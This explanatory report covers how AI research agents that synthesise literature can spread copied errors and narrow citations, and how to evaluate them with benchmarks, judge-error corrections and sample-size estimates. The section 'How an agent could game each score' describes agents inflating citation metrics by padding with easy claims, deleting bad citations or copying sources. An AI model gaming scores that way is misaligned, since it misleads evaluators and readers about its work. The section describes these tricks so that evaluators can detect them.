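The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten models, the variance is ten times the first model's if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression, and accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

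Training on generated data can do harm even when the resulting error is limited. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed mathematically that when even a small, fixed share of the training data is generated, adding more data may stop improving the model. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers therefore disagree partly about what counts as collapse.

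It is still unclear whether a model will learn a particular false claim about drug X. Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's false references because developers often train models on open-access papers. Tay doubts this because any one false reference makes up too little of the training text to influence a model reliably. Niimi's results support Tay, since GPT-4.1 recalled references almost perfectly only when they had about 1,200 citations, and the Williamson article had 43. But a false claim repeated in hundreds of generated reviews would be easier to learn than a single reference. Tay suggests testing whether models produce old, well-known false references more often than expected.

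### Three years of copied errors

A small model shows when copied errors level off and when they keep growing. All its numbers are illustrative. Let E be the number of false statements per 1,000 in this year's reviews. Next year's number is:

E next year = (1 − c) × (b + g × k × E)

- b is the number of new errors per 1,000 statements
- g is the share of reviews that are generated
- k is how strongly generated reviews copy old errors
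- c is the share of errors that someone corrects before the next year

In this model, human authors check the original studies and copy no old errors. If k is 1, generated reviews contain old errors at the same rate as the literature they draw on. If search tools return reviews with errors disproportionately often, k is greater than 1. In Yu, Kim and Kim's simulation, generated articles appeared in the top results at 1.2 times their share of the collection, so the table uses k values of 1 and 1.2.

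Both the starting number and b are 20. In the first row, next year's number is 0.8 × (20 + 0.5 × 1 × 20) = 24.

| Generated (g) | Copying (k) | Corrected (c) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 24 | 26 | 26 | Settles at 27 |
| 90% | 1 | 0% | 38 | 54 | 69 | Settles at 200 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0% | 42 | 65 | 90 | Keeps growing |
| 90% | 1.2 | 20% | 33 | 45 | 55 | Settles at 118 |

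The number of errors levels off if g × k × (1 − c) is below 1, meaning that each old error leads to less than one copy the next year. Above 1, the number grows exponentially until so many statements are false that the formula no longer applies. With 90% of reviews generated and a copying factor of 1.2, correcting about 8% of errors a year is enough to prevent this exponential growth, but even correcting 20% leaves almost six times as many errors as at the start.

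Three years of data would not be enough to tell which case applies, because the values in the second and third rows both rise steadily, and those in the second take about 21 years to come within 10% of their final level. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the correction rate, which nobody has measured well. The first version of İlter's audit projected its results with a model in which errors never disappeared, but he has since withdrawn that projection.

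### Attention to fewer papers

Generated reviews could narrow the literature people read even if every sentence in them were true. Models' preference for highly cited papers could reinforce itself, since each new citation makes the next agent more likely to choose the same papers. If each round of reviews multiplied a famous trial's citation lead over a lesser-known one by 1.4, the lead would be about 2.7 times as large after three rounds (1.4³).

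Ji, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research*, simulated this process with language models in the role of authors. The simulated authors drafted papers, searched for earlier work and chose what to cite. Ji and colleagues compared three versions:

- the search tool offered the 20 most cited papers among the relevant results
- it offered 20 papers at random from 100 relevant ones
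- it worked as in the first version but hid all citation information

Citations were most concentrated when the search tool returned the most cited papers. Returning random papers reduced the concentration with every model and had more effect than hiding the citation information, which made little difference with GPT-3.5. The design of the search tool may therefore matter more than the model's own tendency to cite famous papers.

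The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in practice. Its standard search tool was designed to select highly cited papers, which makes concentration likely. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B) are also old, and real authors know many papers they didn't find through a search. Druck and Smith's results are consistent with the simulation's, though, because the items that few first-round answers mentioned were the most likely to disappear.

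Human authors narrow attention differently, by favouring people close to them in the co-author network. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that about 12% of the references in the human-written lists it examined went to such people, a larger share than in lists from the best AI rankers. But citing more distant researchers does little to help a small trial of drug X by an unknown team if agents still prefer famous papers.

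### Ways to limit the damage

An agent can avoid much false corroboration by following each review's references and citing the original studies. If five reviews of drug X all rest on trial A, the agent will count one piece of evidence instead of five. It may also notice if the reviews misreport the trial. Checking the original studies takes more reading, and paywalls may block access to them.

Labelling texts as human-written or AI-generated could help agents find the originals. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* tested three models and found that adding such labels changed their citation quality by 3% to 18%. The models sometimes favoured sources labelled as human-written. Dishonest publishers could exploit this bias by labelling generated reviews as human work, and even a correct label wouldn't show whether a review is accurate.

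Checking retraction databases identifies a retracted paper, but not the reviews that repeat its finding, and there can be many of these. Science-Based Medicine's *zombie science* describes a paper that received about half of its 667 citations after it was retracted in 2010. A non-existent paper cannot be retracted, so journals have to correct every paper that cites it.

AI can help find these errors, which would raise the correction rate in the model above. İlter used Claude to help prepare verdicts on 326 doubtful references, which he then reviewed himself. Nine of the 13 fabricated references mixed details of real works with false ones. An automatic comparison of author names had flagged only two of those nine, and finding the rest required reading the entries. İlter began the new audit after a reader asked how the original 17% fitted with the paper's other numbers.

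## How to measure a synthesis agent from search to report

A report on drug X can have working links, well-supported sentences and a clear structure but still omit five of the drug's twelve trials. No single score would detect every kind of failure, so evaluators combine several.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) has agents write the related-work sections of 63 recent computer-science papers. These sections are short reviews of earlier research, so the agent's version can be compared with the human author's. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 tasks that need current information from the web. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 difficult exam questions that experts turned into requests for reports.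 Yu and colleagues read the activity logs of two agents, each working through 100 tasks.

| Evaluation | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Report quality; share of citations that support their statements; number of supported citations | Uncited statements; sources the agent missed |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Organisation; essential facts; relevance, fame and coverage of the references; support for claims | Handling of conflicting sources |
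| LiveResearchBench | Presentation; consistency; required content; depth; whether claims have citations | Sources the agent missed; for most agents, whether citations support the claims |
| DEER | 101 points of report quality; support for cited claims and some uncited ones | Sources the agent missed |
| Yu and colleagues | Ignored contradictions, unsupported synthesis and drift from the task, all from the log | Sources the agent missed |

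Wang and colleagues checked whether citations support their claims for only three agents and two kinds of task, and they give the number of errors per report instead of a percentage. Open Deep Research averaged 91.9 errors per market analysis, of which 68.4 were unsupported claims and the rest were dead or irrelevant links. A longer report can contain more errors, so these counts can't be compared with the percentages from other tests.

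None of the five evaluations plants a false document or counts how many cited sources are themselves generated reviews. The benchmark by Xie and colleagues comes closest to testing how agents handle disagreement between sources. One in eight of its questions asks for a figure on which sources conflict or for which no reliable source exists. If there is no reliable figure, an agent gets full marks for answering "not available" with a reason and nothing for a precise number. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 34% on these questions. The questions are about companies and markets, though, and the score doesn't separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

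### Good reports with poor citations

In DeepResearch Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy of 16 systems (94.0%) and the lowest report quality (28.5). Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest report quality (48.9), but its citation accuracy was 81.4%. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between the two scores was −0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. One reason for the weak correlation is that the judge model scores quality without checking sources.

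A model can score well on analysis without doing any research. In DEER, GPT-5.2 without web access scored 6.21 out of 10 for the soundness of its analysis, while OpenAI's deep research agent scored 5.33. For the integrity of their information, the scores were 2.11 and 6.97. GPT-5.2 also judged the analysis, so it may have favoured its own writing. The averages over all seven dimensions were 5.89 and 6.50, which don't show that GPT-5.2 never opened a source.

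In LiveResearchBench, OpenAI's o3 deep research agent scored 85.0 out of 100 for covering the required content but only 30.9 for attaching citations to its claims. Deerflow+, an open-source system, scored lower on coverage (61.6) but higher on citations (81.4).

Patel and colleagues combine seven measures into a geometric mean, the seventh root of their product. OpenAI's agent came first with 0.309, although its citations fully supported only 13.8% of its sentences. It led because of its score on document importance, which compares the median citation count of the agent's sources with that of the human author's sources and so rewards citing famous papers. The agent scored 0.124 on this measure, and the runner-up, a search agent running on o3, scored 0.026. If OpenAI's agent had also scored 0.026, its overall score would have been 0.247, below the runner-up's 0.287.

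### Choices that change the score

A test on the live web resembles real use, but the web changes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. An agent may also find the benchmark's answers online, and Chaganti (2026) notes in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* that this has inflated scores in other tests. Chaganti instead used a frozen collection of 1,062 documents, made up of 63 recent papers and everything they cite. A small language model wrote a brief with citations on each paper's topic, and Chaganti counted how many works from the paper's own reference list the brief cited.

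Because the collection contained every listed work, Chaganti could tell whether the search had failed to find a missing work or the model had failed to cite it. The search found about 43% of the listed works, and the model cited more than 90% of those, so nearly all the loss came from the search. On the live web, an evaluator often can't tell whether the agent could have reached a paper. But the collection held only 1,062 documents, far fewer than an agent normally has to search, so the 43% is a poor guide to searches in practice.

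As a compromise, Patel and colleagues let their agents search arXiv live but hid anything published after the paper they were writing about. Making every system use the same search interface keeps the comparison fair, but it can handicap a system built around its own index. OpenScholar's sources scored only 0.017 out of 1 for relevance, which suggests its search hardly worked under these conditions.

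The evaluator must also decide what to compare a report with. Comparing it with an expert's reference list reveals missing papers, but penalises the agent for citing good papers that the expert left out. A rubric, which lists points a good report should cover, lets the agent use any source but won't reveal a missing trial unless the rubric's author knew about it. Longer rubrics aren't necessarily better. In DEER, breaking broad criteria into 101 specific points slightly lowered the judge models' average correlation with human experts, from 0.66 to 0.64. Adding a specialist's notes on what each report should contain raised it to 0.73.

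Du and colleagues score each report against a reference report, with 50 meaning the two are equally good. Gemini's deep research agent wrote the references and a Gemini model judged the reports, so the scores may favour reports that resemble Gemini's. The benchmark's scores had a 99.5% correlation with human scores, but this figure is based on the average scores of only four agents, and a plain prompt reached 98.9%. When choosing the better of two reports, the judge agreed with experts 71.3% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (68.4%).

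To check a citation, a judge can download the cited page again or use a stored copy of the text the agent read. A fresh download shows what a reader would find, including a dead link, but the page may have changed since the agent read it. A stored copy lets the judge test whether the agent was faithful to what it read. Evaluators should ideally do both, because a claim can pass one check and fail the other.

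The amount of source text stored also affects the scores. Patel and colleagues checked generated sections against the exact passages the model had received. For the human-written sections, they had only the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, so the automatic scores came out too low. In a small sample checked by hand, 90% of the human citations supported the claim.

Finally, evaluators can score the finished report or the whole activity log. *DeepResearch Bench* scores only reports, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that this doesn't adequately reflect an agent's ability to search. The results of Yu and colleagues support the argument:

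| Result | Open-deep-research | Step-deep-research |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 0.536 | 0.480 |
| Citation score | 0.468 | 0.414 |
| Runs with no error in the log | 44 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Runs with unsupported synthesis | 25 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The final scores differ by about 5 points, but the gap in the logs is much larger. Part of that gap may come from the judge, because GPT-5 labelled the errors and open-deep-research also runs on GPT-5. Companies often keep their agents' logs private, so this kind of analysis works best on systems that the evaluator runs. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes tracked search, a way to prepare such a system so that it records how the agent got from each page to the next.

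### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model passes some unsupported claims and rejects some supported ones. Let Se, its sensitivity, be the share of supported claims that it passes, and let Sp, its specificity, be the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The claims it passes are then a mixture of the two kinds:

observed rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

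corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 claim-citation pairs. The judge agreed with them on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. It passed 78.0% of the citations from OpenAI's deep research agent. Corrected for the judge's errors, the rate is (0.780 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.700 / 0.88, or about 79.5%.

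The correction is small here, but it is uncertain because people checked only 100 pairs. If 25 of those pairs were unsupported, 92% specificity means the judge classified 23 of them correctly, and its true specificity could be from about 75% to 98%. The corrected rate would then range from about 75% to 81%.

The correction magnifies errors much more when the judge is weaker. Patel and colleagues had a model decide which of the human author's references were essential. Measured against human annotators' labels, the model had a sensitivity of about 0.52 and a specificity of about 0.80, so the formula divides by only 0.32. A 5-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about 16 points in the corrected rate.

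Many evaluations report only how often the judge agrees with people overall, which is not enough to correct for the judge's errors. If 80% of an agent's claims are supported, a judge that passes every claim will agree with people 80% of the time without distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. Se + Sp − 1 is then 0, so the correction formula can't give an estimate.

Two judges can produce similar averages without scoring individual claims reliably. Chaganti had two models score the same 9,226 claims. One found 51.2% supported and the other 52.1%, but they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the claims. Neither model had been compared with human judges on that material.

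The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often for every agent. If it does, the correction will widen the gaps between scores slightly but won't change the ranking. But a judge probably recognises support more reliably when a sentence stays close to its source, so an agent that paraphrases more freely may get lower scores for equally faithful work. Checking a sample from each agent by hand would show whether this happens.

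The software can also make mistakes before the judge gives a verdict. In DEER, the model that extracts claims from reports found about 91% of the claims human annotators had identified. The correction doesn't account for the claims the model missed.

### How many claims to check

If the verdicts are independent and the true rate is p, the number of pairs needed for a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points is:

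n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.05²

This gives 385 pairs if p is 50%, the worst case, and 246 if p is 80%.

Verdicts from one report are not independent, however. If an agent misreads a trial of drug X, it may repeat the mistake in four sentences, and an evaluator who checks all four learns little more than from checking one. The usual adjustment multiplies n by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

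Here m is the number of pairs checked in each report, and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within a report are, from 0 (no more alike than verdicts from different reports) to 1 (identical).

Chaganti's data allow a rough estimate of ρ. Each version of the system made about 20 cited claims on each of 63 questions. The 95% interval for one comparison between two versions was about ±5.5 points. It would have been about ±3.9 if the claims were independent. Squaring the ratio of these two widths gives a design effect of about 2, which implies a ρ of about 0.05. Other comparisons in the study imply smaller values, but other agents may have larger ones. The table uses a ρ of 0.05 and a true rate of 50%.

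| Pairs checked per report | Design effect | Pairs needed | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 461 | 93 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 750 | 38 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,286 | 23 |

Checking more pairs per report soon stops helping. With this ρ, an evaluator needs at least 20 reports, however many pairs each one contains.

Correcting for judge error also increases the number of pairs an evaluator needs, because the correction widens the margin of error when it adjusts the rate. The increase is about 29% with the judge from *DeepResearch Bench*. With a judge as weak as the one that labelled essential references, the evaluator needs almost ten times as many pairs, and having people check a smaller sample would be cheaper.

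### A protocol for the whole workflow

An evaluator could test every stage with about 40 questions from recent systematic reviews, whose included studies are known. The agent must not see these reviews. Jung and colleagues also hid the reviews in their test on health questions. The evaluator saves the activity log, the text of every page the agent reads and the final report, and then reports six results separately. The table shows which parts are established and which are proposed here. Combining them is also a proposal.

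| Result | How to measure it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Studies found | Share of the included studies that appear in the search results, and share that the report cites | Published |
| Skew of the chosen papers | Citation counts relative to included studies on the same topic from the same year; a prestige-swap test | Swap test and comparison of medians published; matching by year proposed here |
| Response to disagreement | Conditional deference after adding a false review to a collection of real trials | Published for business records; use with trials proposed here |
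| Existence of references | Share that match no known work after a person has checked the software's warnings | Published |
| Support for claims | Citation recall and precision, corrected for judge error | Published |
| Generated reviews | Share of cited sources that are AI-generated reviews, corrected for the detector's errors | Published for web pages; use with reviews proposed here |

The disagreement test needs two controls, which are also proposals. In the first, the evaluator adds a correct new document instead of a false one, to catch an agent that distrusts anything that conflicts with its first results. In the second, the evaluator asks a question that no eligible study addresses, and the agent should answer that there is no evidence, as in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues.

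For a question like the one about drug X, the evaluator should also count favourable and unfavourable studies separately. Suppose two agents each cite seven of the twelve trials. One cites all seven favourable trials, and the other cites four favourable and three that found no effect. Their coverage is equal, but only the second agent's reader learns that the trials disagree.

### Two agents with the same citation recall

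Here are results for two invented agents. The 40 reviews include 500 studies in total, and the evaluator checks 20 sentences from each report, or 800 per agent.

| Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Included studies in the search results | 300 (60%) | 400 (80%) |
| Included studies cited | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |
| Matched citation ratio | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Conditional deference | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
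| Fabricated references | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) |
| Citation recall as judged | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Citation recall after correction | 80% | 80% |
| Generated reviews as detected | 96 of 800 (12%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Generated reviews after correction | 9.3% | 1.3% |

The agents look equally good on citation recall alone, but Agent 2 cites 50% more studies. The margin of error for citation recall is about 4.5 points for each agent, using the judge from *DeepResearch Bench* and a ρ of 0.05.

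The log helps explain the difference. Agent 1 cites two thirds of the studies it finds, and Agent 2 cites three quarters. At the same rate, Agent 1 would have cited about 267 studies if it had found 400. Better searching would therefore close about two thirds of the gap, so Agent 1's designers should improve its search first.

The difference in conditional deference could easily be chance, because each agent answered only 30 questions correctly before the evaluator added the false document.

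Correcting for detector errors can change a comparison substantially when the thing being counted is rare, as generated reviews are here. The example assumes a detector that finds 80% of generated reviews and wrongly flags 5% of other sources. Agent 1 appears to cite generated reviews twice as often as Agent 2 before correction, and seven times as often after it. The gap widens because most of the sources flagged for Agent 2 are false alarms.

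### How an agent could game each score

An agent trained to raise one score may learn to do so without writing better reviews. The simplest way is to add easy claims and cite them. Suppose a report makes ten difficult statements about the trials of drug X and has full support for seven, a citation recall of 70%. Adding ten sentences of background, such as "high blood pressure is common", each with a suitable citation, would raise recall to 85%. To catch this, an evaluator can check whether the report contains the essential facts from the human review, as Patel and colleagues do.

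An agent can also drop claims that are hard to support. Chaganti tested a filter that removed unsupported claims from finished briefs. The share of cited claims with support rose from 43.7% to 68.9%, but the share of listed papers that the briefs cited fell from 38.5% to 26.7%. Removing unsupported claims is useful, but the higher support rate partly reflects a narrower review.

An agent can raise any score that ignores uncited statements by removing bad citations. Suppose a report makes 20 statements and cites sources for 16 of them, but the sources support only 12. Under *DeepResearch Bench*'s definition, citation accuracy is 12/16, or 75%. If the agent deletes the four bad citations but keeps the statements, accuracy rises to 100%, and readers can no longer see which sources to check for those statements. Citation recall stays at 12/20, or 60%, so reporting both scores shows that 40% of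 the statements still lack a supporting citation. *DeepResearch Bench* also reports the number of supported citations per task, which was 9.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 111.2 for Gemini's agent. But an agent could raise this number by writing longer reports.

DEER partly prevents this by looking for the source of an uncited claim. A model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and checks the claim against their citations. For example, if a report cites a source for a rise in solar cell efficiency and then explains the rise in the next sentence without a citation, the explanation is checked against the same source. But DEER does not check claims with no identifiable source, so an agent could avoid the check by making claims unrelated to anything it cites. An evaluator should therefore report how many claims the check leaves out.

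Copying sentences from the sources also raises support scores. Evaluators can detect copying by measuring how many sentences closely match a source passage, and they can score the remaining sentences separately. They shouldn't penalise every match, because a short quotation is sometimes the most accurate way to report a finding.

An agent can also inflate its search and selection scores. Search sensitivity rewards long lists of results, so it should be reported with precision. Adding a few famous papers to every report could raise the document importance score in *DeepScholar-Bench*. The matched citation ratio is harder to exploit this way because its ideal value is about 1, and values above or below that count as skew.

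### Combining support with coverage

A combined measure can stop an agent from gaining much by trading coverage for support. Chaganti multiplies the two:

trustworthy coverage = share of cited claims with support × share of listed papers cited

Chaganti calls the second share citation recall, a term that usually refers to support for sentences. In the filter test, the product rose only from 0.168 to 0.184, although support alone rose by 25 points. If we treat the invented agents' 80% citation recall as their share of supported claims, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for Agent 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for Agent 2.

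Chaganti's main experiment shows why the separate shares are still needed. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised support from 45% to 58%, but the share of listed papers cited stayed near 40%, so the product rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. The longer extracts greatly improved support, but a designer who saw only the product might conclude that they hardly helped and miss that the search was limiting the result.

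Supplying the listed papers directly had the opposite effect. With 400 characters per source, the share of listed papers cited rose from 40% to 63%, but support fell from 45% to 37%. Chaganti suggests that having the right papers led the model to make harder claims, which it couldn't support from such short extracts. Measuring only support would miss the improvement in source selection.

The product can also mislead because its two parts may refer to different sources. Suppose an agent makes twelve claims about drug X, each with one citation. Six of the claims cite six different trials from the list of twelve, and the agent misreports all six. The other six claims accurately describe web pages that aren't on the list. Half of the claims are supported and half of the trials are cited, so trustworthy coverage is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the report describes none of the trials correctly.

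A more direct measure, proposed here, would count the listed studies whose main result the report states correctly and supports with a citation to that study. The agent in this example would score 0 out of 12. Someone would have to record every study's main result in advance, but systematic reviewers often publish these results in their tables. Most of the tricks described above would fail, because background sentences, deleted citations and accurate claims about other sources would not raise the count. An agent could still score well by copying each result from an abstract, without explaining why the trials disagree, so the test of disagreement would still be needed.
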